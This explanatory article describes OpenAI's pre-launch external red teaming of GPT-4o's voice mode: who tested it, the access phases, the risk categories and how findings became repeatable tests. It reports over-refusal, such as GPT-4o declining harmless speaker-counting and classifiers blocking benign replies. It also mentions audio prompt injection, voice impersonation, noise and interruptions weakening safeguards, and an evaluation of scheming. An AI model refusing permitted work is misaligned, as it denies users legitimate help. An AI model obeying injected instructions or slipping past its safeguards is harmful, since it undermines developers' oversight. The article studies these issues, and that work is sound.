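# Pre-launch external red teaming of GPT-4o's speech-to-speech voice mode

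## What GPT-4o's voice mode was and why it needed new tests

GPT-4o is an AI model from OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It works with sound and images as well as text, and ChatGPT users could talk to it through a feature called Advanced Voice Mode. Before releasing that feature, OpenAI had more than 100 people from outside the company search it for harmful, unsafe or unexpected behaviour, a practice called external red teaming. The testing ran from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI announced the model on 13 May. It postponed the voice feature in June, opened it to a small group of users that summer, and published its main account of the testing on 8 August.

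OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports what the model can do, which risks OpenAI looked for, what it did about them and how well that worked. The card concentrates on voice but also covers text and images, so its overall risk rating can mislead readers interested in voice. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, because of the model's persuasiveness in writing. OpenAI rated its persuasiveness in speech "low", and the tests in the other risk categories concerned text. The card is available as a web page and a PDF, which have mostly identical wording but differ in some figures.

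### From three models to one

ChatGPT had offered spoken conversation since September 2023, using a chain of three models. As OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), a speech recognition model, Whisper, turned the user's words into text. A language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud in one of five voices that OpenAI had made with professional voice actors. Because the models ran one after another, users waited an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the new model.

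GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single neural network that handles every input and output. OpenAI calls it an "autoregressive omni model". "Autoregressive" means that the model generates its output piece by piece, with each new piece depending on everything that came before. "Omni" means that it accepts text, audio, images and video, and generates text, audio and images. A model that takes in speech and generates speech directly is called a speech-to-speech model. GPT-4o could begin answering in as little as 232 milliseconds after a user stopped talking. The average was 320 milliseconds, about a seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4. OpenAI described this as similar to human response times in conversation.

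Like the earlier design, Advanced Voice Mode worked in turns. It waited for silence before it replied, so a short pause or a noise in the room could make it start talking too early. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) gives this as one reason for its successor, a family of models that can listen and speak at once and that began to replace it in ChatGPT in July 2026.

In May 2024, many people thought they were using GPT-4o's voice when they were not. The ChatGPT app offered a "4o" option and a headphone button for speaking, but Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out that the button still started the old chain, with GPT-4o as the text model in the middle. OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app a day later. Most ordinary users' opinions of "GPT-4o's voice" from that spring are therefore about the old chain.

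### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT, "I'm fine, I'll be home by eight." She has a Glasgow accent, her voice is shaking, and a loudspeaker behind her is announcing a train. In the older chain, Whisper passes only her seven words to the language model, which cannot tell from them that the speaker is a woman, sounds Scottish, is probably not fine, or is standing in a station. OpenAI said GPT-4 could not observe tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and could not produce laughter, singing or emotion. According to *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech models, only text passes between the parts of such a chain, so nothing else about the voice can influence the language model.

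*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how thorough the loss is. It reports on a contest between systems meant to hide who is speaking while preserving the words and the emotion. One entry was roughly the old ChatGPT chain without the language model: Whisper transcribed each recording and a speech synthesiser read the transcript in another voice. The organisers then tried to match disguised recordings to their speakers, using a speaker-recognition program trained on speech from the same disguising system. The program's equal error rate, measured at the setting where it accepts false matches as often as it rejects true ones, was about 48%, and guessing would give 50%. The process preserved most of the words but lost most of the emotion.

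The older chain therefore protected its users' privacy by accident. GPT-4 never received their voices, so it didn't need to be trained not to identify them. GPT-4o does receive the voice, and could in principle recognise the woman from Glasgow, or infer her nationality or, with much less justification, her level of education from her accent.

GPT-4o could also imitate the user's voice. In the older chain of three models, the speaking voice was a setting on the last model, and the user's voice could not affect it. GPT-4o generates the sound itself, continuing a conversation that already contains the user's voice. OpenAI already knew that a short recording was enough to imitate someone. Its Voice Engine model, which supplied the older feature's preset voices, needs only text and a single 15-second sample to generate speech closely resembling the speaker, according to *Navigating the Challenges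 and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). In 2023, OpenAI had named fraud and the impersonation of public figures as risks of this technology, and had addressed them by limiting its use to voice chat with the actors' voices. That limit was easy to maintain while users couldn't supply a sample, but with GPT-4o they supply one every time they speak.

The evidence is mixed on how much models use the sound they receive. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on eight traits of people in some 22,000 recordings. The nine open-source models identified the speaker's gender correctly 93% of the time on average. When the researchers supplied transcripts instead of recordings, accuracy across the traits fell below random guessing (refusals counted as wrong answers), so the information was plainly in the sound. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*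 (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an October 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model with a chain of Whisper and a text model. GPT-4o was better at classifying accents and detecting which part of a word a speaker stressed. The chain was better at some tasks for which the words alone are enough, such as counting the individual speech sounds in a recording.

Other results are less impressive. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with chains, and in three cases the chain used the same language model as the speech model. On sorting news items by topic, one speech model, Ultravox, agreed closely with its matching chain (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Pitch and loudness could still be recovered from Ultravox's internal workings, but removing them lowered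 its score on recognising emotion by only about three percentage points, so it was making little use of them. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) found that models without special training for the task typically had equal error rates above 20% when deciding whether two recordings came from the same person.

Neither result concerns GPT-4o itself, and Billa's experiments did not test imitation, since the models answered in text. They do suggest that a model with access to a voice may still be bad at recognising it. That is only partly reassuring, since someone may act on a wrong identification and cause harm. A developer also cannot tell from a model's design which of these abilities it has picked up in training, so someone has to test the model.

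The new design also meant that OpenAI's existing safety work might not carry over. In the earlier chain, everything the user and ChatGPT said existed as text at some point, so refusals the language model had learned in text also applied to speech, and a text filter could check the whole conversation. It was unclear whether those refusals would hold in a speech-to-speech model, where the request and the answer were both sound. OpenAI wrote in its May announcement that the "audio modalities present a variety of novel risks", and that day it released only text and image input and text output.

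### Inside the model and outside it

Developers can build a safeguard in two places. The first is the model itself, which they change through post-training. After the first, very large stage of training, they train the model further on examples or ratings of the behaviour they want. OpenAI used post-training to teach GPT-4o to refuse requests to name a person from the sound of their voice. The company also filtered the data for the first stage, but it thinks most effective safeguards come later, because filtering training data cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

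The second place is outside the model, where a classifier can check the user's input or the model's output. A classifier is a separate program that sorts material into categories, such as "violent" and "not violent", so that the surrounding system can block material in unwanted categories. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text classifier over transcripts of the conversation and built a new one that checks the sound of the model's voice.

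Post-training and classifiers have different weaknesses. Post-training can teach a model to answer one question and refuse another that sounds much like it, but this is only a tendency, and an unusual request or a poor recording may fall outside what the model has learned. A classifier does not depend on the model responding correctly, and a developer can replace it without changing the model, but it catches only what it was made to catch. A classifier that works from transcripts misses whatever they leave out, so it loses the same information as the old chain. Live speech makes the job harder because an output classifier has to assess a reply that is already under way.

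OpenAI combined the two differently for different risks:

| Risk | Post-training | Classifiers and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Examples of good answers all use approved voices | Checks the voice during the reply |
| Naming a speaker from their voice | Refusal | None listed |
| Inferring a speaker's traits | Refusal or a cautious answer, depending on the trait | None listed |
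| Reproducing copyrighted material | Refusal | Text filters; filters that detect music |
| Speech that breaks OpenAI's content rules | Refusals first learned in text | Checks transcripts of both sides |
| Erotic and violent speech | None listed | Checks a transcript of the user's side |

OpenAI listed post-training as the only mitigation for the two risks that concern the speaker's privacy. The card describes no other safeguard if the model fails to refuse.

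### Precision, recall and over-refusal

A classifier's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that it catches. If the model slips into the wrong voice in 20 of 1,000 spoken replies, and a classifier raises 24 alarms, of which 18 are correct, its precision is 18 out of 24, or 0.75, and its recall is 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The other six alarms interrupt replies that had nothing wrong with them.

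Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only two replies in 1,000 were in the wrong voice, the same classifier would still raise about six false alarms but only about two correct ones, so its precision would fall to about 25%. Its recall would not change. Precision measured on a test set with many wrong-voice replies can therefore be far higher than precision in actual use.

The six needless interruptions are a form of over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of requests that the system should have allowed. Both classifiers and models do this. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to count the speakers in a recording, a task they considered to raise no safety concern. They suspected that its safeguards were the cause, although the model may have learned to decline tasks it does badly. Evaluators need to measure over-refusal alongside safety because a model that refused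 every request would score perfectly on any test that counted only harmful answers.

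## Who the outside testers were and what they could test

Precision, recall and refusal rates are useful only once a developer knows what to measure. In early 2024, nobody had a settled list of what could go wrong when a model hears and speaks directly, and OpenAI asked outsiders to help draw one up. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that human testers are especially useful when a system is new and has no reliable benchmarks yet. Their white paper explains how the company chooses testers, what it gives them access to and what it does with their findings. It is an insiders' account, since three of its four authors worked on GPT-4o's safety.

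### What external red teaming is

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, which played war games on a table with red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency later used red teams to probe classified computer systems for weaknesses, and AI companies borrowed the term from computer security.

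When OpenAI advertised for outside testers in 2023, it acknowledged that people in AI used "red teaming" loosely, for anything from open-ended exploration of a model's abilities to automated attacks by another model. The company was working on clearer terms, partly "to avoid false assurances", but kept using "red teaming" for simplicity.

Besides external red teaming, a company can use an internal red team of employees, which often starts first and can examine things the company won't show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. It can also use automated red teaming, in which software or another AI model produces the attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers can produce many attacks but have tended either to repeat known tricks or to invent new ones that don't work. OpenAI uses all of these methods. In the GPT-4o campaign, it had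 outsiders hold conversations with the model.

The limited release that summer was a different kind of test because the voice mode went to paying customers who had not been asked to look for faults. Any fault they ran into had already reached the public.

In the PDF of the system card, OpenAI thanks three "Red Teaming Organizations": METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. METR and Apollo did not examine whether GPT-4o could copy a voice or recognise a speaker, and the card does not describe Virtue AI's work. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo after it had released GPT-4o with text output only, and it notes that the third-party assessments concentrated on text and vision. METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, gave the model long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and computer use (86 tasks according to the PDF, 77 according to the web page).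 It found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo, which studies whether models might deceive the people overseeing them, ran 14 tasks on whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about others' beliefs. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", meaning that it would game its overseers in pursuit of a goal.

### The people

OpenAI's more than 100 testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The PDF lists 97 people but doesn't give their employers, countries or specialities. The others may have preferred to stay anonymous, or OpenAI may have counted staff of the three organisations in its total.

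A footnote lists 26 fields of expertise reported by the testers themselves, including chemistry, law, child safety, finance, biometrics and steganography (the hiding of messages inside other material). The same fields appear in the same order in OpenAI's 2023 call for testers, so the footnote looks like the list of options from an application form. It doesn't give the number of testers in each field. The list has no entry for phonetics, acoustics or audio engineering, the subjects closest to the new risks. People with that knowledge may have taken part under "biometrics" or "languages and linguistics", but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

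The testers spoke 45 languages between them, but OpenAI has not said how many they used with the model. With about 100 testers, some languages probably had only one or two speakers. That might be enough to find the worst problems in a text model, but each speaker tests a voice model with only one accent, age and pitch, and a safeguard that works for one person may fail for the next. OpenAI did learn from the testers' multilingual recordings that the classifier checking the model's voice performed unevenly across languages.

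The 2023 call was for the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts the company could invite to individual projects. OpenAI asked for expertise in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It did not require technical ability or experience with AI. Members might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chose the members for each project and preferred fresh perspectives in later ones. It has not said how many of GPT-4o's testers came from this pool, though the identical lists of fields suggest that many did.

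Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI decides which of a model's risks to test before it looks for suitable testers. Its staff ask who might be harmed, by whom and how, drawing on early test results, past problems and the product's expected uses. For GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they gave more weight to misleading pictures and to bias in how it depicted people. Employees usually set the first priorities because they know the model best, and outsiders can then refine or add to them. This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but if no employee has thought of a risk, OpenAI may not recruit anyone with the right background to spot it.

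### Four phases of access

OpenAI ran the campaign in four phases. Testers worked first with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, and then with release candidates.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One turn |
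| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One turn or several |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several turns |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Several turns in real time |

The tester counts for the individual phases add up to 170, but OpenAI describes the whole group only as "more than 100", so some people probably served in more than one phase. If there were 105 testers, for example, each took part in 1.6 phases on average. Returning testers can compare versions and try old attacks on new safeguards, but they may also keep looking for problems in the same places.

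Ahmad and colleagues compare what testers can learn from different versions of a model. They do not match these versions to the phases of the GPT-4o campaign, but it is fairly clear which correspond.

The ten testers in phase 1 had the least finished version of the model. OpenAI first mentions safeguards in phase 2, so the phase 1 checkpoints may have had few or none. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal what it is capable of before it has been trained to refuse, and early testing leaves the developer time to change the training. But early models are awkward to use and often less capable than the finished product, and their faults may disappear as training continues. Phase 1 was also limited to single turns, in which a tester made one request and the model gave one answer. After a refusal, a tester could start again with different wording but could not try to persuade the model over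 a longer conversation.

In phase 2, 30 people tested the early safeguards, sometimes in conversations of several turns. They could check whether the model refused what it should, but not how safe the final product would be, because OpenAI was still building it. The same applies to phase 3, which was much larger. OpenAI used that phase to improve the safeguards further, so it may have fixed some of the weaknesses testers found before it released the product, and later changes may have introduced new ones.

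Before phase 4, all testers used an internal OpenAI tool. In phase 4 they used Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT's iPhone app, as customers would, and the conversations were reviewed and tagged in the internal tool. OpenAI lists real-time conversation only for this phase, and some faults are hard to provoke without it. For instance, OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that interrupting the model while it was speaking could weaken its safeguards.

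Even a test in the finished app may not cover every safeguard. Ahmad and colleagues point out that versions tested before release may lack the systems that detect and respond to abuse in a live product, for example by acting against a user's account. The full set of safeguards is in place only after release, when the public is already using the product.

Two other kinds of access are missing from OpenAI's description of the phases. One is a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer every request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions giving such models to outside experts for later tests of biological risk. Without one, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model is refusing to do something or is unable to do it. If GPT-4o declines to name a speaker, it may have recognised the voice and followed its training,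 or it may have failed to recognise the voice. In the first case, a cleverly worded request might still elicit the name. Testers in phase 1 probably had the best chance of finding out which it was, but there were only ten of them.

The other is an API, which lets software send requests to the model directly. A tester with API access can write a program that tries the same attack in hundreds of voices, rather than talking to a phone one conversation at a time. Outside testing of GPT-4o's API was still under way when OpenAI published the card in August.

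OpenAI gives dates for the whole campaign but not for each phase. It announced GPT-4o in May, a little over halfway through the campaign, and there is no public record of how many people had tested the voice by then.

### What OpenAI asked the testers to look for

OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, to assess new risks and to try to defeat the safeguards as the company developed them. Their work covered 13 categories:

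- **Content:** disallowed material such as illegal erotic content, violence and self-harm; misinformation and disinformation; bias; copyright.
- **Privacy and judgments about people:** identifying a person; private information; geolocation, or working out where someone is; "ungrounded inference", a claim about a speaker that audio alone cannot establish, such as their intelligence; "sensitive trait attribution", a claim that audio could plausibly support, such as their accent.
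- **Deception and relationships:** fraud and impersonation; the model's perception of emotions and users' tendency to treat it as a person.
- **General abilities:** natural science; performance in different languages.

Much of this would apply to a text model too. The testers included several scientists, one of whom found that GPT-4o could follow research-level quantum physics and called it "useful for a more intelligent brainstorming partner". OpenAI's published example is a typed question about an optics experiment. We therefore can't tell from the total of more than 100 testers how much of the work tested the voice. The 65 people in phase 4 did test it, since the model could answer them only in speech.

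It's also unclear how far the testers followed OpenAI's list and how far they added to it. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI often gives people open-ended instructions for exploratory work, while for more structured work it may specify the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the results. OpenAI has not published the instructions for GPT-4o. In the PDF, it says its preparation started with a list of potential risks of speech-to-speech models, and that the testers found others through exploration. The web page doesn't mention the initial list. The white paper credits the testers with discovering that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

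OpenAI also tells testers how to record what they find. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a typical record contains the request and response (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk rating and notes on how the tester chose it. The rating might be low, medium or high, or a number on a scale. They acknowledge that these formats need to develop as conversations get longer and involve more than text. A transcript of a voice test, for example, would not show that the model had answered in a mocking tone.

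Afterwards, OpenAI's staff sort through the records and decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some of the material into repeatable tests. The white paper acknowledges that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but it sets out no formal way for testers to contest a decision.

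### How independent the testers were

Ahmad and colleagues list "independent assessment" among four benefits of external red teaming, arguing that outside experts make results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. For GPT-4o, this claim holds for what the testers noticed, but much less for what happened afterward.

The testers came from outside OpenAI and had knowledge that the company could not easily have assembled in-house. For example, some heard the model speak languages other than English with a non-native accent, which an English-speaking engineer would probably miss. OpenAI also published unflattering findings, including a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's.

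OpenAI chose the testers, decided which versions they tested and with which tools, judged their findings and wrote the public account. The testers did not sign off on the account's conclusions. In the PDF, OpenAI states that taking part "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies, so the list of 97 names is not evidence that any tester considered the voice mode ready for release.

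Testers got the model to repeat false claims aloud and make up conspiracy theories. They worried that such misinformation might be more persuasive in speech than in text, especially if a user told the model to sound emotional. OpenAI reported the concern and referred readers to its own study of persuasion, with over 3,800 participants. In that study, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human recordings did, and its live conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The study is relevant, but it measured hypothetical party preferences, not whether people believed a false story that the model told with emotion, which was the testers' concern. Readers cannot find out whether OpenAI's response satisfied the testers.

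The terms of the work could also discourage public criticism. In 2023, OpenAI promised to pay members of its network for each project but gave no rates. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that its projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or remained confidential indefinitely. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives testers an unfair advantage over rivals in research or business. It may also give testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company that decides whom to invite next, although there is no evidence that anyone withheld criticism for this reason.

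In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its later agreements with organisations that assess models before release. The organisations had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and the confidential material included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. The contracts of GPT-4o's individual testers are not public and may have differed. If they were similar, a tester who recorded an early checkpoint misbehaving could not have released the recording without OpenAI's permission, even after the launch, because OpenAI never released that checkpoint.

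Ahmad and colleagues point out that an effective attack can help people do harm if it becomes public before the company has fixed the weakness. That justifies withholding the wording of an attack, but it is a poor reason to withhold how many hours people spent testing or how many of them spoke Arabic.

In 2023, OpenAI called its red teaming network a complement to practices such as third-party audits. By 2025, it distinguished red teaming from "independent evaluations". Red teaming stress-tests safeguards and supplies data for OpenAI's own evaluations, while in independent evaluations outside teams use their own methods to reach their own conclusions. By that standard, METR's work on GPT-4o was an independent evaluation, and METR published its own full report. The voice tests were red teaming, and the system card describes no independent evaluation of the voice mode.

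### Criticism of the practice

Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have adopted the term "red teaming" but lost much of its purpose. A red team, they say, should question a plan from the start, including whether the product is a good idea and what incentives its makers have. AI companies mostly test something they have already built, and they concentrate on faults in the model while neglecting how people and institutions will use it. Majumdar and colleagues add that red teaming becomes performative without a process for acting on the findings.

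Parts of this criticism fit GPT-4o better than others. Testers began on early checkpoints, but by then OpenAI had already built a speech-to-speech model, and nothing in the card suggests that the company asked outsiders whether it should. But the testing categories included users' relationships with the model, which concern people as much as software. OpenAI also changed its safeguards between phases and turned findings into tests, so the charge of mere performance seems too strong. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that most testing takes place only in English, and the GPT-4o campaign appears to have been better than most in this respect.

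Others object to the lack of outside control. A journalist for Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's GPT models, and compared red teaming unfavorably with the crash tests of the US road safety regulator. No federal law governed red teaming when the article appeared, and each company had its own approach. The journalist concluded that incomplete transparency and "a lack of true independent oversight" put the public at risk. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that red teaming needs to be accompanied by thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI did have thresholds for GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, but it set them itself, and they concerned catastrophic risks. The card gives no threshold for, say, how often the model could name a stranger from their voice before OpenAI would delay the launch.

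The white paper acknowledges other limits. A test captures a model at one moment, and the model may change soon afterward. Testing by experts is expensive, which is one reason OpenAI tries to turn experts' findings into automated tests. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The work can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read or hear disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. These protections may matter more for speech, because OpenAI thought erotic or violent content could be more harmful when spoken than when written. OpenAI has not described what support GPT-4o's testers received.

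Lama Ahmad, the white paper's first author, leads OpenAI's outside assessments. In a talk summarised in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Ahmad called red teaming a measurement tool and not a definitive solution. Even "measurement" overstates what a campaign like this one can do, because experts who deliberately look for faults can show that one exists but not how often ordinary users will meet it. If they find nothing, that means little unless we know how long they looked.

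### What the testers have said, and what is still missing

Detailed public accounts of the voice tests are scarce, perhaps because of the confidentiality terms. One is *OpenAI*, a case study by the security company ControlPlane, where Torin van den Bulk, one of the 97 named testers, worked. Van den Bulk had live access to checkpoints, and the testing evolved as OpenAI adapted its safeguards. The work on GPT-4o included attempts at impersonation and "audio-based prompt injection", in which an attacker uses sound to give the model instructions that override its developer's. The case study fits the phases OpenAI describes, but the system card does not mention prompt injection by voice.

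The case study is less reliable on what the testing achieved. It is a marketing page, and most of its figures for GPT-4o come from the system card. ControlPlane says early attacks by voice led OpenAI to enforce preset voices, but OpenAI had already limited ChatGPT to actors' voices in 2023. ControlPlane also claims that problems such as poor audio and repeated misinformation led to expanded monitoring and new classifiers, but in the card OpenAI describes the safeguards for those problems as "nascent or still in development".

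OpenAI has not published the figures that would show how thorough the search was, such as the hours worked, the number of conversations, the number of problems found, or the number of testers for each language or risk. If the testers rated the severity of their findings, as the white paper describes, those ratings are not public either. The web page includes only two recordings from nearly four months of testing. One is of the outburst in the tester's voice, and in the other a tester gets an early version of the model to make a claim about a speaker's traits.

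OpenAI has since given more detail about the testing of at least one model, the smaller o3-mini. According to ControlPlane's summary of the system card, 14.2% of the testers' attempts concerned bioterrorism, 13.8% hacking and 8.5% weapons. Fellow testers and third parties also rated the safety of the answers, which let OpenAI check each tester's own judgment. A similar breakdown by subject for GPT-4o would show how many attempts involved impersonation and how many had nothing to do with the voice.

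## How findings became measurements, and what the test voices left out

A recording of GPT-4o misbehaving shows only that one version of the model did so once. OpenAI kept changing the model during red teaming, so it also needed to know whether the next version would do the same thing, and how often. That required repeatable tests. OpenAI built some from what its testers had found, and made others by using a synthetic voice to read its existing written tests to the model.

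### From a recording to a repeatable test

Suppose a tester plays the model a recording of a stranger and gets it to guess the stranger's religion. OpenAI's staff first decide what the model should have done, which here is refuse. They then search the testers' records for similar requests. They may find only five or six, too few for a useful measurement, so they write more or have a language model write them. They turn the desired behaviour into a question with a definite answer, such as "Did the model refuse?" A person or a program answers it for every reply, and the share of correct replies is the model's score. When a new checkpoint is ready, the staff run the whole set again on it.

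OpenAI describes most of these steps for GPT-4o, but only in general terms. The testers' data prompted several of OpenAI's quantitative tests, and "in some cases" OpenAI used their insights to generate synthetic examples. Its criteria included whether a reply broke a policy and whether the model refused. On the web page, OpenAI says it used automatic graders and manual labelling, but the PDF has "and / or", so some tests may have had no human check. OpenAI evidently ran at least two tests more than once, since the card compares an early version of the model with the released one on naming speakers and inferring their traits.

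Ahmad and colleagues give a fuller example from the image generator DALL-E 3. Testers had found gaps in its safeguards against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers' own. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether that language model had refused each bad prompt or made it acceptable.

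Some findings did not fit fully under an existing policy. When GPT-4o imitated a tester's voice, the behaviour was related to fraud and impersonation, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that it was also a product fault, because the assistant should keep to the voice it has been given. This criterion was clear, although a grader had to examine the audio itself to apply it. OpenAI also reused testers' recordings to check whether safeguards, such as the voice classifier, worked across many voices.

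This process is better at showing whether a known fault has gone away than at finding related faults. Synthetic examples tend to resemble their seeds, so a thousand of them may cover only the few kinds of request that testers happened to try. A finding may also never become a test. Testers heard GPT-4o speak foreign languages with a non-native accent and got it to repeat false stories aloud, but the card gives no score for either.

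### Reading written tests aloud

OpenAI already had text tests of its models' knowledge and refusals. It adapted them for a speech-to-speech model by converting the questions to audio with Voice Engine, its voice-imitation model. GPT-4o responded in speech, and OpenAI scored the words of each answer. It examined the sound only where necessary, in the tests for speaking in the wrong voice. This method produced many tests quickly and let OpenAI give the model the same requests in text and in speech. The card's scores for refusing disallowed requests in speech come from this method.

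OpenAI acknowledges three limits of the method, one of which is that some questions don't work when read aloud. Its example of an unsuitable question is a mathematics problem that defines two operations on polynomials using arrows, derivative notation and nested brackets, which a listener can't hear close. Its example of a suitable one asks how much more light a telescope 50 cm across can gather than an eye with a 5 mm pupil. Text that depends on spacing or layout causes the same trouble as formulas. OpenAI left such questions out or reworked them, and argued that users were unlikely to speak them anyway. It still warned that any mistake in its results might come from either GPT-4o or Voice Engine.

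A garbled question makes the model look less capable than it is in a knowledge test, but it can make the model look safer than it is in a safety test. If Voice Engine garbles a request for help with a crime and GPT-4o replies with something irrelevant, a grader who looks only for harmful answers will pass the reply.

OpenAI was also unsure whether the recordings resembled what users would send. It tested a range of accents but conceded that intonation, emotion, background noise and people talking over one another might change how the model behaves. The wording is probably unrepresentative too, because written tests consist of finished sentences, while speakers hesitate, correct themselves and trail off.

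The remaining limit is that a transcript of the model's reply does not record background noises, sound effects or a change of voice. OpenAI had a separate classifier for changes of voice and filters that detected music, but the card describes no equivalent check for sound effects or background noise.

### The accent test

If GPT-4o understood a woman with a Glasgow accent less well than it understood an actor in a studio, it would give her worse answers. If her accent also affected which requests it refused, its safeguards would work better for some people than for others. OpenAI tried to prevent both problems by including a diverse set of voices in post-training, then tested whether this had worked.

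In the test, GPT-4o always answered in the same preset voice, "shimmer". Only the voice asking the questions changed. OpenAI compared two groups of voices, all of them produced by Voice Engine:

- three of OpenAI's own system voices
- imitations of 27 people from a wide range of countries, of mixed genders, all speaking English

The questions came from four existing tests of ability. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag and LAMBADA test whether a model can continue a text sensibly. OpenAI used a fixed random sample of each. From MMLU it took only 12 subjects, including anatomy, sociology and world religions, and left out those with a lot of mathematical or scientific notation. It warned readers not to compare the scores with published results on the same tests. To test safety, it used an internal set of conversations and checked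 whether the model complied and refused consistently.

GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" on all four tests of ability with the 27 human voices than with the system voices. OpenAI did not find that the model's behaviour on the safety set varied with the voice.

This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that could barely follow foreign accents would have done much worse. But the card doesn't give the number of questions or conversations, or name the statistical test OpenAI used. A small sample can easily fail to show a real difference. The charts also compare the two groups, not individual voices. If GPT-4o had scored 20 points lower for only one of the 27 people, the group's average would have fallen by less than one point.

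Voice Engine generated the spoken questions from a sample of each of the 27 people's voices. This made the test practical, since nobody had to read out thousands of questions. However, a synthetic voice may reproduce a person's pitch and still soften their accent, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked for this. The origin of the samples is also a little unclear. The card says they came from "two data campaigns". According to Ahmad and colleagues, the range of voices and accents in the red teaming data helped OpenAI create these tests, so the testers' own voices may have been among the 27.

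All the samples were in English, so the test didn't measure whether GPT-4o treats speakers of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic alike, or understands Portuguese as well from Lisbon as from São Paulo. In a footnote that appears on the web page but not in the PDF, OpenAI acknowledges this limit and recommends that future tests cover accents in other languages.

A voice model can also treat speakers unequally by answering them all fluently but judging them differently. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 audio models for this with 840 synthetic recordings of about 20 seconds each. The recordings varied in features such as the speaker's gender, age, accent and apparent wealth, and the models had to make decisions about hiring, university admission and loans. Scores ranged from 0 (extremely unfair) to 1 (perfectly fair). GPT-4o Audio, the version available through OpenAI's API, scored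 0.26 for its decisions, which was also the average for all the models. On questions about social stereotypes, it scored 0.93 against an average of 0.33.

Li and colleagues attribute the low score to their extreme test scenarios, in which GPT-4o sacrificed fairness to give an answer. The score combines seven traits, so it does not isolate the effect of accent. Still, it suggests that a model can refuse the same requests from everyone, as OpenAI found, while letting a person's voice affect a decision about that person.

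### Noise, echo and interruptions

During its own testing and the external red teaming, OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that low-quality audio, background noise and echoes weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. Interruptions, whether deliberate or accidental, seemed to have a similar effect. These are all ordinary conditions for a phone app. OpenAI gives no rates or examples and does not say which safeguards were weakened.

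This could happen in at least two ways. The model might misrecognize the words of a request and fail to detect that it is harmful. Or it might recognize every word but fail to refuse because its refusal training used clean recordings. Better speech recognition would fix only the first problem.

GPT-4o seems to hear quite well through noise. *AudioJudge* (2025) had GPT-4o Audio choose the better of two spoken answers, or declare a tie, with increasing amounts of white noise. Even when the speech was only about a quarter more powerful than the noise, the model kept 85% of its original choices of a winner and 73% of its ties. A model that could hear nothing would have matched its earlier judgments about a third of the time. The experiment did not test refusals, but it makes simple mishearing a less likely explanation, at least when the noise is a steady hiss.

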